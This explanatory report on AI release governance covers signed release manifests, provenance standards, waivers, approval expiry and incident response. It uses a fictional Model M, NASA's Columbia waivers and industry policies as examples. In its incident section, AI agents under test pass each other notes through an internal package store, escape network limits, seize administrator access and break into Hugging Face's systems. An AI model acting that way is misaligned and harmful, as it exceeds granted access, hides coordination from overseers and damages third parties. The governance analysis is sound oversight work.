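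The malicious packages carried valid signed statements that named the correct project and release process. A customer who checked the project and the process would have accepted the packages. SLSA notes that the standard verification tools don't check whether the release run succeeded, although an alert for packages published from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

An AI developer could make the same mistake if its release program checked only that M's files came from the right training system. The program also needs to check the test results and the approval. The training and testing servers should have no access to the approver's signing key.

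### Tying the record to the product

Engineers call a file's fingerprint a hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical.

The approver then signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the approver should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because the manifest contains the hashes of all the other files, a single signature can make changes to any file in the bundle detectable.

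Even when records are signed, a company can discard an embarrassing one and sign a new one. An append-only log makes this harder, because people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. The log's operator regularly publishes a hash that depends on every entry. If someone later deletes M's failed test, outsiders who saved an earlier hash can see that the log no longer matches it. The evaluators should add each test plan before the test and each result as soon as it is ready, since nobody can use the log to detect the loss of a result that was never added.

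Sigstore, a free signing service, combines signatures with a log of this kind. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system gets a certificate that identifies the person or program signing the model and is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to its log, so a company can discover that a rogue employee has signed a model in its name, but only if someone at the company watches the log.

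#### A check before deployment

The remaining step is a program that refuses to run anything that differs from the approved version. For M, it would work as follows:

1. Calculate the hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and tools on the server.
2. Compare them with the hashes in the manifest.
3. Verify the signatures of the head of evaluation, the head of security and the approver.
4. Confirm that the approval covers the intended users and has not expired.
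5. Start the model only if every check succeeds.

Engineers can build much of this with existing tools. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrated a group of servers that read a model's list of components before running it. The servers refused to run a correctly signed model because of its licence. A similar rule could block a model whose approval had expired.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a check that can allow, block or quarantine a model. If a model from a public website lacks enough evidence about its origin, the check quarantines it, records what is missing, and leaves the decision to a person. This is sensible for models from other developers, many of whom have never signed anything. A company has less excuse for lacking evidence about its own model, so it should block the release if that evidence is missing. The proposal is a short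 position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet reported how well the check works.

The program should repeat the comparison regularly after launch, because engineers change prompts and filters much more often than weights. It should also close access when M's 30-day approval ends, because the servers could run for months. A daily comparison of the running filters with the approved ones might have shown Anthropic much sooner that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors' chats, if the comparison had covered the contractors' system.

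People outside the company can run such checks only on a model they can download. If M stays on the company's servers, users have to trust that the company is running the approved version. Sharif notes that no system in commercial use signs each answer in a way that links it to a particular model version, and proposes a chain of signatures from the training data to the answer. The proposal is one person's draft for an internet standard and has not been agreed.

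Other developers are working on the reverse problem of preventing approved weights from running on the wrong machine. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method from the company OPAQUE. The method's public demonstration uses made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it does not yet show that the method would stop a thief.

### Signing and provenance tools in 2026

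Four tools or standards cover different parts of M's record. None covers all of it, mainly because their designers wanted to protect users from tampered files rather than document a release decision.

#### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry group that develops security tools. Its model-signing format contains a list of files with their hashes and one signature over the whole list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the list can include weights, settings, datasets and the tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. The signature is in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

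Some large distributors already use the format. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac said that the upload software of Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, also signs models. Maruseac leads OpenSSF's work on AI and works on security at OpenAI. He said that people can't tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that security researchers have uploaded malicious models labelled as Meta's Llama to show that people can't rely on a familiar name.

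The current format allows only one signed claim per file, so a developer signing every test result and every change to a model could need dozens of files. OpenSSF plans to combine claims in a single file in version 2. These could include evaluation scores or a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another.

In July 2026 the group was still discussing how to do this. One proposal puts each signed claim on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. In a release record, someone would most want to delete a failed test. A further signature over the complete list would make the deletion visible.

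#### In-toto

OpenSSF's format uses in-toto, a general format for signed claims about files. An in-toto claim gives a file's hash and states something about the file, such as where it came from. A plain signature links a file to someone's key, while a claim about the file's origin can also name the source code and the process that built it (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

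A company could use in-toto to sign statements such as "M failed this test" or "the approver accepted this risk". Other companies' software could display these statements but could not act on them unless the industry agreed on their wording and meaning.

#### SLSA

SLSA (2025) released the current version of its security levels, 1.2, in November 2025. This version added requirements for writing and reviewing source code to the existing requirements for building that code into a finished product.

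At the second build level, a hosted service builds the software and signs a record of what it did. The third level also requires isolation, so that one build cannot interfere with another or access the signing key. SLSA explains that isolation would have prevented the TanStack attack, but the build service did not meet that requirement, although several reports stated that the packages had met the third level.

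An independent group can also protect software users by rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing the two builds. Developers of frontier models mostly lack this protection, because repeating the training would be extremely expensive and unlikely to produce identical weights. They therefore depend more heavily on records they make during training and testing.

SLSA also recommends a format for a "verification summary", in which a trusted checker examines several claims and signs one conclusion. In a confidential evaluation, an outside auditor could read M's private logs and use this format to publish a signed statement that the logs support the reported result. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer have to rely only on the company.

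#### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published a list of what one should contain for an AI system (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The list has seven parts, which cover the document itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The listed items include hashes for models and datasets and a signature from whoever compiled the document.

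The G7 list is voluntary and adds to the general requirements for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. It gives M's record a good inventory of components, including the datasets for its evaluations. But it has no fields for thresholds, approvals, dissent or waivers, which is unsurprising because the agencies designed it to help people find and fix security weaknesses. They considered a field for how independently a system can act but left it out for now.

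Agreement on these lists is still incomplete. A month after the G7 publication, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) concluded that using AI bills of materials on a large scale would require consensus on their minimum contents and standards. Sharif adds that the two main file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origin but give readers no cryptographic way to verify it. To address this, Tan and colleagues propose combining a CycloneDX list with signed claims about the same file.

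Adoption is uneven too. An October talk on the OpenSSF (2026) conference programme said AI models were still outside the established systems for tracking software. The speakers listed unsigned models, scattered records of their origins, training environments that nobody could verify, and histories that people could alter without detection. NVIDIA's signed catalogue shows that the lack of signatures can be fixed, at least for models that people download.

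### SAGE's signed release manifest

SAGE comes closer to a full release record, because its manifest includes the risk limits and approvals as well as the components. A program can release a candidate only when all these conditions hold:

- The signatures on the manifest are valid, and the manifest has not expired.
- No finding that should block release is still open.
- The manifest confirms that access controls, monitoring, rollback, the security review and independent approval are all in place.
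- The estimated risk is within the limit in each of six areas: cyberattacks, dangerous materials, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment.

Eslamimehr writes the last condition as *q*_d ≤ *β*_d, where *q*_d is the evidence of risk in area *d* and *β*_d is the limit. Separate security and safety approvers sign the hash of the manifest. The release program also checks that the model on the server is the one in the manifest. A significant change ends the approval, and the candidate then needs a new evaluation and new signatures.

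Because every condition must hold, a good result in one area cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere. Eslamimehr proves that a blocked candidate stays blocked if someone tightens a limit, adds an open finding, removes a safeguard or lets the manifest expire. This follows directly from the rule, since none of these changes can make a failed condition pass.

The proof does not cover somebody raising a limit. If M's *q*_d is 2.6% and its limit *β*_d is 2%, the program refuses M, but it would accept M if the limit were 3%. The program cannot change the limit, and a changed manifest needs new signatures. SAGE therefore depends on the two approvers to notice a raised limit and refuse to sign.

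SAGE's treatment of exceptions is also too rigid for M's limited release. The manifest can list accepted risks, but the release rule has no term for a waiver, so the company could not release M to even one vetted user while its result was above the limit. The company would have to set a higher limit for vetted users, and the new record would show a pass. A separate condition for a signed waiver, limited to certain users and with an end date, would keep the failure on record.

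SAGE is a proposed design. Eslamimehr used a program called PRISM to check a simplified model of it with eight states, such as "staged" and "live". The check confirmed that a release in this model requires every condition to be met, that a breach leads to containment or rollback, and that an expired or changed manifest takes the system offline. Eslamimehr specified the signing, access and rollback services but didn't put them into operation. The results show that the rules are consistent with each other, but not whether the design would work in a company where engineers are in a hurry and servers fail.

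### What a signature proves

If the approver has kept the private key safe, a valid signature on M's record proves who approved the release and that nobody has changed the record since. It does not prove that the tests were good. The signature would be just as valid if the evaluators had used easy prompts, or an AI grader that missed half of the harmful answers. Eslamimehr makes a similar point about hashes, which can show that two records are identical but not that either is true.

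Even the signer's identity is uncertain if someone has stolen a key or login. Nesbitt notes that when a website signs the packages people upload, it gives a package uploaded with a stolen login the same signature as a genuine one. A company can reduce this risk by keeping approvers' keys on separate security devices and requiring two people to sign.

Signatures are still useful, because without them an investigator might spend weeks establishing which version of a document is genuine. But someone then has to judge the tests themselves, so the record must also describe in detail how the evaluators ran them.

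### Standards for reporting evaluations

Several standards specify what evaluators should report, but they serve different readers. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to help people decide whether a model suits their purpose. The system cards that frontier developers publish grew out of this idea. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a more detailed standard for reports on dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. The EU's code of practice describes a report for regulators, and in-toto's test-result format is meant to be read by software.

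| Standard | What evaluators report | What M's record would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Intended use, test data, measures, and results for different groups | How hard the testers tried, and the release threshold |
| STREAM | The version tested, elicitation, grading, uncertainty, human comparisons, and how the results support the conclusion | Approvals, waivers and fingerprints |
| EU code's Model Report | Methods, results, reasons for going ahead, and random samples of inputs and outputs | Signed links between the results and the exact files |
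| In-toto test result | The test settings, an overall pass, warning or failure, and which tests passed or failed | Uncertainty, and the reasons for choosing the test |
| G7 bill of materials | Security measures and operating performance | Test methods, thresholds and the decision |

STREAM is the best of these for judging whether a dangerous-capability test was sound. In-toto's format would allow M's result to be the single word "failed". A report in the style of STREAM would also explain who or what graded the answers, how the testers tried to get around the safeguards, and how much the uncertainty matters. For a capability test, it would compare the model with people, since a score of 60% means little to a reader who doesn't know whether a beginner would get 10% or 70%.

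In-toto is better than STREAM for showing which file the result belongs to, but the two standards work well together. M's evaluators could write a report that follows STREAM, put the report's hash in the manifest and sign a short in-toto claim that M failed. A deployment program could act on the claim, while an investigator could read the report.

If an AI model graded the answers, the report should also compare the grader's verdicts with human verdicts, as Zeloni and colleagues require. It should state how often the human graders agreed with each other, and identify the exact AI grader, its instructions and its pass mark.

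A company can complete every line of a reporting template and still have run a poor test. Reading some of the model's answers is a good way to find out whether it did, so the random samples in the EU's code are especially useful. But if the company chooses the samples, readers have to trust that the choice was random. To avoid this, M's evaluators could record a separate fingerprint, or hash, for each of the 400 answers before anyone outside sees them. An auditor could then pick 20 numbers between 1 and 400, ask for those answers, and use the hashes to check that the company had not replaced any of them.

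## Waivers, expiry and withdrawal

The fictional model M failed its test, but the company openly released it to its first users under a waiver, which is a recorded permission to release a model that misses a stated requirement. The danger is that a waiver meant for one month can last for years, especially if nobody has to renew it.

### What a valid waiver states

A waiver should be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether the company is still keeping to it. The table sets out M's waiver, W-3.

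| Part | In M's waiver | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirement | The upper bound on harmful answers must be below 2%; M's is 2.6% | People use the waiver to excuse other failures |
| Reason | Hospitals need help finding security flaws now | Nobody notices when the reason has gone |
| Added protection | An extra filter that locks an account after three blocked requests | Other people bear the whole extra risk |
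| Limits on users | At most 1,000 vetted hospital security staff | Access spreads to people whom nobody assessed |
| Risk owner | Head of product | Nobody watches the risk from day to day |
| Requester and approver | The head of product asks; the approver decides | Someone excuses their own failure |
| End date | 19 April 2026, after 30 days | The exception becomes permanent |
| Closing test | 1,200 new prompts, with at most 15 harmful answers | People argue about whether the problem is solved |

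People have to review a waiver again when it reaches its end date, and a closing test prevents them from deciding based on how they feel about the model that week.

The limits also have to reduce the specific risk at issue. Restricting M to 1,000 vetted people makes misuse by criminals much less likely, but it would do little about the risk of an agent copying its own weights to another computer, since one user is enough to start such an agent. A company should therefore list in advance the requirements that nobody can waive.

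### Thirty days for model M

The case for W-3 depends mostly on the extra filter. M's test counted each prompt separately, but a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has a 2.6% chance of success, an attacker who makes 35 attempts has about a 60% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the filter locks the account after three failures, the chance falls to 1 − 0.974³, or about 8%. The tested system already had the lock, but it didn't affect the score because the evaluators sent every prompt from a fresh account.

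This calculation assumes that the filter detects every failed attempt and that an attacker has only one account. The evaluators should check both assumptions before anyone can use the model. The filter will also lock out some honest users, because people who defend hospital networks ask many questions about attacks.

While the 1,000 users work with M, the evaluators run the larger test. If M gives 15 or fewer harmful answers, it meets the requirement and no longer needs a waiver, so the approver can sign a new approval. If it gives 16 or more, or the test isn't finished, the approver cannot renew, and the deployment program closes every account at the end of 19 April. No one has to decide to end access, which matters because some hospitals will have come to rely on M by then and few people will want to take it away.

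The hospitals need to know this from the start. Even if M's true rate is only 1.25%, M has only slightly better than an even chance of passing, so they should have a plan for 20 April.

Suppose the evaluators count 18 harmful answers, a rate of 1.5% with an upper bound of about 2.2%. M narrowly fails again. Thirty days without harm would be weak evidence of safety, because 1,000 vetted professionals probably include no determined attacker, so the company should expect a quiet month even if M is easy to misuse. A second waiver should require a new reason and the consent of somebody above the approver, such as the board's risk committee, so that a series of short extensions doesn't become a permanent release.

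### Columbia's 3,233 waivers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) investigated both the physical cause and how NASA had come to accept so many risks.

NASA kept a list of 5,396 hazards and put 4,222 of them in the most critical class, in which a component's failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, and 3,233 of the hazards in this class, about three-quarters, had one. More than 36% of these waivers had gone ten years without a review. The Board took this as a sign that NASA was not watching closely for changes in risk.

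In 1988, a committee that examined NASA's practice after the Challenger disaster had already found few consistent criteria for granting or refusing waivers. The written justifications tended to defend the design and sometimes did not address significant evidence against it.

These figures show weak control over accepted risks, but they do not show that a waiver caused the crash. The foam was a similar problem recorded in different documents. NASA already had a hazard report on debris strikes, and foam had hit a booster on a flight in 2002. At the review before the next flight, managers restated their earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. At the review for Columbia's last flight, which came later, managers did not discuss the 2002 strike.

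NASA then spent two years checking every waiver, including those for less critical parts. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that the total fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands of the old waivers concerned parts that no longer flew, systems NASA had redesigned, or procedures that no longer mattered. Some were duplicates, and a single type of problem could produce hundreds of entries.

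The clean-up suggests that the Board was partly wrong to treat the growing number of waivers as a measure of growing risk, since most of them described no live danger. But the clutter was itself a danger, because managers could not easily find the few hundred waivers that mattered among thousands. An earlier review team, which Kelly quotes, had written that NASA's handling of waivers made the accepted risks "invisible" to the managers who approved launches.

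An AI developer will have far fewer waivers, but they can still combine badly. One might allow slow review of flagged sessions, and another might allow filters that nobody has tested in Portuguese. Even if each is reasonable alone, together they could let an attacker work in Portuguese for several days before anyone looked. The approver should therefore see every waiver in force at each release decision, and somebody should delete the ones that no longer apply.

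### An independent authority over waivers

At the time of the accident, the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its schedule and budget. They also controlled its technical requirements and the waivers to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported.

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, which would write the standards and have sole power to grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

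This approach to waivers came partly from the US Navy. After losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding. A SUBSAFE manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and another that checks compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers. The Board also studied the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident and likewise kept waiver decisions away from the people responsible for cost and schedule.

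These records are impressive, but the Navy programmes also had intensive training, long-serving leaders and stable budgets, so nobody can say how much of their success came from the rule on waivers. In the Board's third example, rockets that the independent Aerospace Corporation checked for the US Air Force had a 2.9% probability of failure, against 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups may also have differed in many other ways.

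M's waiver falls short of the Board's standard. The approver did not request it, which is the minimum, but the approver also answers for the launch and may want it to go ahead. A company could get closer to the standard by also requiring the head of safety policy to sign, so that either person could refuse the waiver. The head of safety policy writes the thresholds and gains nothing from meeting a launch date.

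A body that isn't affected by delays may refuse waivers too often, and teams that expect a refusal may reinterpret the requirement instead of asking. That would be worse than a waiver because it leaves no record. To prevent this, the company can give the second signatory a deadline of a few days and ask for written reasons, which the board can review if the refusals look excessive.

### Why approvals also expire

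Approval needs an end date even when a model passes every test, because the evidence covers a particular system, a particular set of users and the attacks known at the time, and any of these can change. Five kinds of event should reopen the decision before that date.

| Trigger | Why the old evidence may no longer hold | What M's evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Behaviour can change in ways nobody intended, as with GPT-4o's flattery | Repeat the capability and safeguard tests |
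| New tools | M could carry out an attack as well as describe one | Test M with the tools connected |
| Wider access | New users have other skills and intentions | Attack the safeguards as those users might |
| Better ways of drawing out abilities | The first tests may have underestimated M | Repeat the capability tests with the new method |
| An incident | A safeguard has failed in practice | Find the cause, test the repair and reassess the residual risk |

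Better elicitation is the easiest of these to miss because the product itself doesn't change. An outside researcher may publish a technique that makes M much better at finding software flaws, and M's fingerprints will still match its record. OpenAI allows for this by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone at the company also has to follow the research and check whether each new technique works on models already in use.

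A fixed expiry date catches problems that the triggers miss. How long an approval should last is a matter of judgement. If renewals are due every two weeks, staff will probably sign them without reading them. If an approval lasts two years, most of the evidence for it could be out of date before it expires. Thirty days suits M because its approval depends on a waiver. Six months might suit a model that passed comfortably and changes little.

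*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that a customer's software can check before it runs a model. The certificate would state its conditions and expiry date, and the issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a new rule. The issuer would also publish each revocation, so a hospital and its insurer, for example, would see the same status. This is one researcher's design and no regulator uses it, but a developer could publish the status of its own approvals in a similar way.

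### How OpenAI and Anthropic review old decisions

OpenAI reviews its older decisions mainly through its Model Reports, which record why it considers a model's risks acceptable. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates the report if it has good reason to think something has seriously weakened that justification. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections that raise the risk, and a serious incident. It may also run a lighter set of tests when it releases an updated version.

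Every six months, OpenAI checks whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

The last of these exceptions saves paperwork but could leave a gap. People may keep using the old model after its successor arrives, and the successor may not arrive at all, as when OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra. An exception for unchanged capabilities also doesn't account for changes in the world around the model, though OpenAI's other triggers may cover some of them.

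Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not anything has changed, with a cut-off date at most 30 days before publication. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, a duty that OpenAI's framework lacks in this form. Anthropic should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

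This duty helps outsiders hold the company accountable, but they can learn of departures late. Departures generally appear in the next Risk Report, so if a safeguard lapses the day after one report's cut-off date, the public might not hear of it for about seven months. Anthropic also decides which departures are noteworthy, and it can report only those that somebody has noticed. Its filters for blocking help with biological weapons were off for some contractors' chats for eleven months.

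A waiver is also different from a report on a departure. The company needs a waiver before it drops a protection, while an approver can still refuse or ask for a substitute, whereas a later report can only explain what happened.

Neither company's policy sets an end date for a release. If OpenAI postpones its six-monthly decision or Anthropic publishes late, the models stay available. Either company could change this by making approval lapse when a review is, say, 30 days overdue. Customers would dislike the uncertainty, but the executives responsible would have a strong reason to finish the review on time.

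### From detection to renewed approval

Suppose that on 10 April, three weeks into M's limited release, a user gets it to write a working attack on a hospital's network. The company first has to find out. OpenAI lists several ways it might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. In M's case, the filter flags the session and an employee reads it the same afternoon.

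The incident lead then triages the problem, deciding how serious it is and who needs to know based on whether the attack works, whether anyone has used it, and whether other users could get the same result. The incident lead should set a time limit for triage, because people can always find one more thing to check. If the answers are still unclear when time runs out, the incident lead should assume the worse case.

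The incident lead then restricts access. If the trick depends on something unusual about one account, locking that account may be enough. If anyone could copy it, the lead closes M to all 1,000 users, which took 14 minutes in the rehearsal. Staff save the logs before they change anything, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. They also warn the hospital, which can do more than anyone else to limit the damage.

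Rollback means returning to an earlier version that the company still trusts. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o because it had a previous version to restore. M has no earlier release, so its users lose the tool. Where an older version does exist, someone should try the attack on it before restoring it, because it may have the same weakness.

The company then reports the incident to the authorities if the law requires it, and investigates the cause. Engineers repair the filter, which makes the system a new release candidate. The evaluators test it with new prompts and the attack that succeeded. The approver reads the results and the incident record, then signs a new decision to release the system or refuses to release it.

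### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI had to carry out most of these steps in July 2026. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

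The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere. The table combines the company's technical report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes in Artifactory and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
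| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Staff traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, and the tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | Traced a new alert, stopped the test, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

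The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

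OpenAI had at least two good chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The warning on 27 June is the more striking, because the responders chose the wrong response even though they had correctly worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.

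The second chance came on 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident. OpenAI states that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although other staff had seen it. The response team fixed the weakness the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents reached the internet again by another route. Anyone who had to sign a renewed approval for those tests would have had reason to ask why the agents were attacking Artifactory and whether they would try again.

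OpenAI's later response was much stronger. Early on 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that the agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents created. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It now decides separately whether each kind of work can resume, with network restrictions and monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

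OpenAI has also changed how it responds when its monitors flag an agent. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have had to show that the 27 June test was safe to continue, whereas they let it run because they saw no need to stop it.

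OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company is judging the system on an incident it already understands, and the next one may look different.

### Who may withdraw a model

Whoever is on call at night should share the incident lead's power to suspend a released model without asking the product team. Product staff have customers to think about and will often see a problem first as a threat to revenue. They also may not answer the phone overnight. The incident lead can tell them immediately after closing access.

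A needless suspension usually interrupts service for a few hours, while a delay can do far more harm. The agents at OpenAI reached Hugging Face's private code less than two days after first attacking its production systems. A company should expect some false alarms and not punish anyone who raises one in good faith, or the next person will wait for more proof.

Withdrawal can also cause harm. A hospital using M to fight off an attack could lose it while the attack is still under way. The incident plan should therefore include narrower steps, such as locking some accounts or switching off one feature, and should tell users what to do if M is fully suspended. The approver should review any full suspension within a day, so that one person cannot use an emergency power to keep a model off the market.

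OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration when a model behaves in unintended ways. The person who shuts a system down should not be the one who approves restarting it, because after several bad days that person may be under the most pressure to bring it back.

### Reporting deadlines

Developers may also have to report an incident to a government, often before they know its full cause. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that have signed it.

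| Rules | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours, to the state | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The company learns that its model was involved |

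Under the EU code, the company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If M's attack had permanently disabled a hospital's systems, the company would have to send its first report within two days. It could not wait for engineers to finish their investigation, so the incident plan should name the person who sends an incomplete report on time.

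The rules differ in which incidents they cover. California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so California's deadline probably applied only if the agents' conduct counted as that kind of deception.

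All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of a problem, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the break-in, and told the public the next day. Measured from 20 July, that was faster than any of the ordinary deadlines would require.

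### Why nobody can recall released weights

Finding every copy of a model is hard, even for the company that made it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and its weights were locked away. On 29 July they found another, little-used version and shut that down too. They moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began to change the encryption keys.

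None of this is possible once strangers have downloaded the weights, because each copy works without contacting the developer. The developer can take down its own file and withdraw the licence, but a criminal will ignore the licence and can get the file from someone else. Releasing a repaired version doesn't help much either, because anyone who prefers the dangerous one can keep it.

A temporary waiver therefore makes no sense for downloadable weights. If the company published M's weights under W-3, the 1,000-user limit would fail as soon as one user shared the file, and the waiver's expiry on 19 April would have no effect. The approver would have to accept M's failed result permanently, for all users, without the extra filter.

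## Audits, laws and government review

Someone outside the company could use Model M's release record to check the company's decision, but only if they were allowed to read the record. They could check three things.

A procedural reviewer would check whether the company followed its own rules. M would do well, because a named approver signed the waiver, the dissent is on file and the approval has an end date. A substantive reviewer would check whether the conclusion was sound, and might object that the waiver depends on a filter that an attacker could get around by using several accounts. A government with power over releases could agree with both reviewers and still block M's release because it thinks the risk to hospitals is too high.

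People often call audits, laws and government reviews "independent oversight", which can mislead. A procedural review checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company can pass even if those promises were weak.

### Checking the procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) specifies that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check, for example, that the last Risk Report came out within six months, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved it, and that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. Most of these checks involve dates and signatures, so the reviewer could do them without knowing any biology.

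The policy has no rules on who may carry out the procedural review, and it doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found late tests and missing elicitation techniques. A procedural review can find problems like these, but the 2024 review wasn't independent.

A procedural review can also miss a serious failure. A reviewer who checked only that each report existed and had the right signatures would not have noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors' chats. Someone had to compare the description of the filters with the running systems to find that lapse.

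### When Anthropic must get a second opinion

Anthropic's policy also provides for external review of its Risk Reports, including the quality of their reasoning. This review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, a condition GovAI calls a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that finding.

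The first condition is hard to apply because Anthropic can cross the research threshold through its overall progress rather than through any one model. On a strict reading, the company could have met its own threshold, as it told investors in November 2026, without having a model that triggers the review. The Trust can close this gap by requesting an external review of any Risk Report.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, reputation and success. This last rule is difficult to satisfy in full, because even a nonprofit that takes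 no money from developers needs their permission to see the material it would review.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, so the reviewers can influence the next decision more easily than the current one. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs.

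Anthropic may redact more from the public version of the report than from the reviewers' version. The public version may omit trade secrets, private details, information that could help someone cause harm, and anything the law forbids Anthropic to disclose, but Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction. It may redact the reviewers' version only where it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. The reviewers then say whether they think the public redactions were reasonable. They may criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct, but they may not reveal confidential information.

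### What METR found in the February 2026 report

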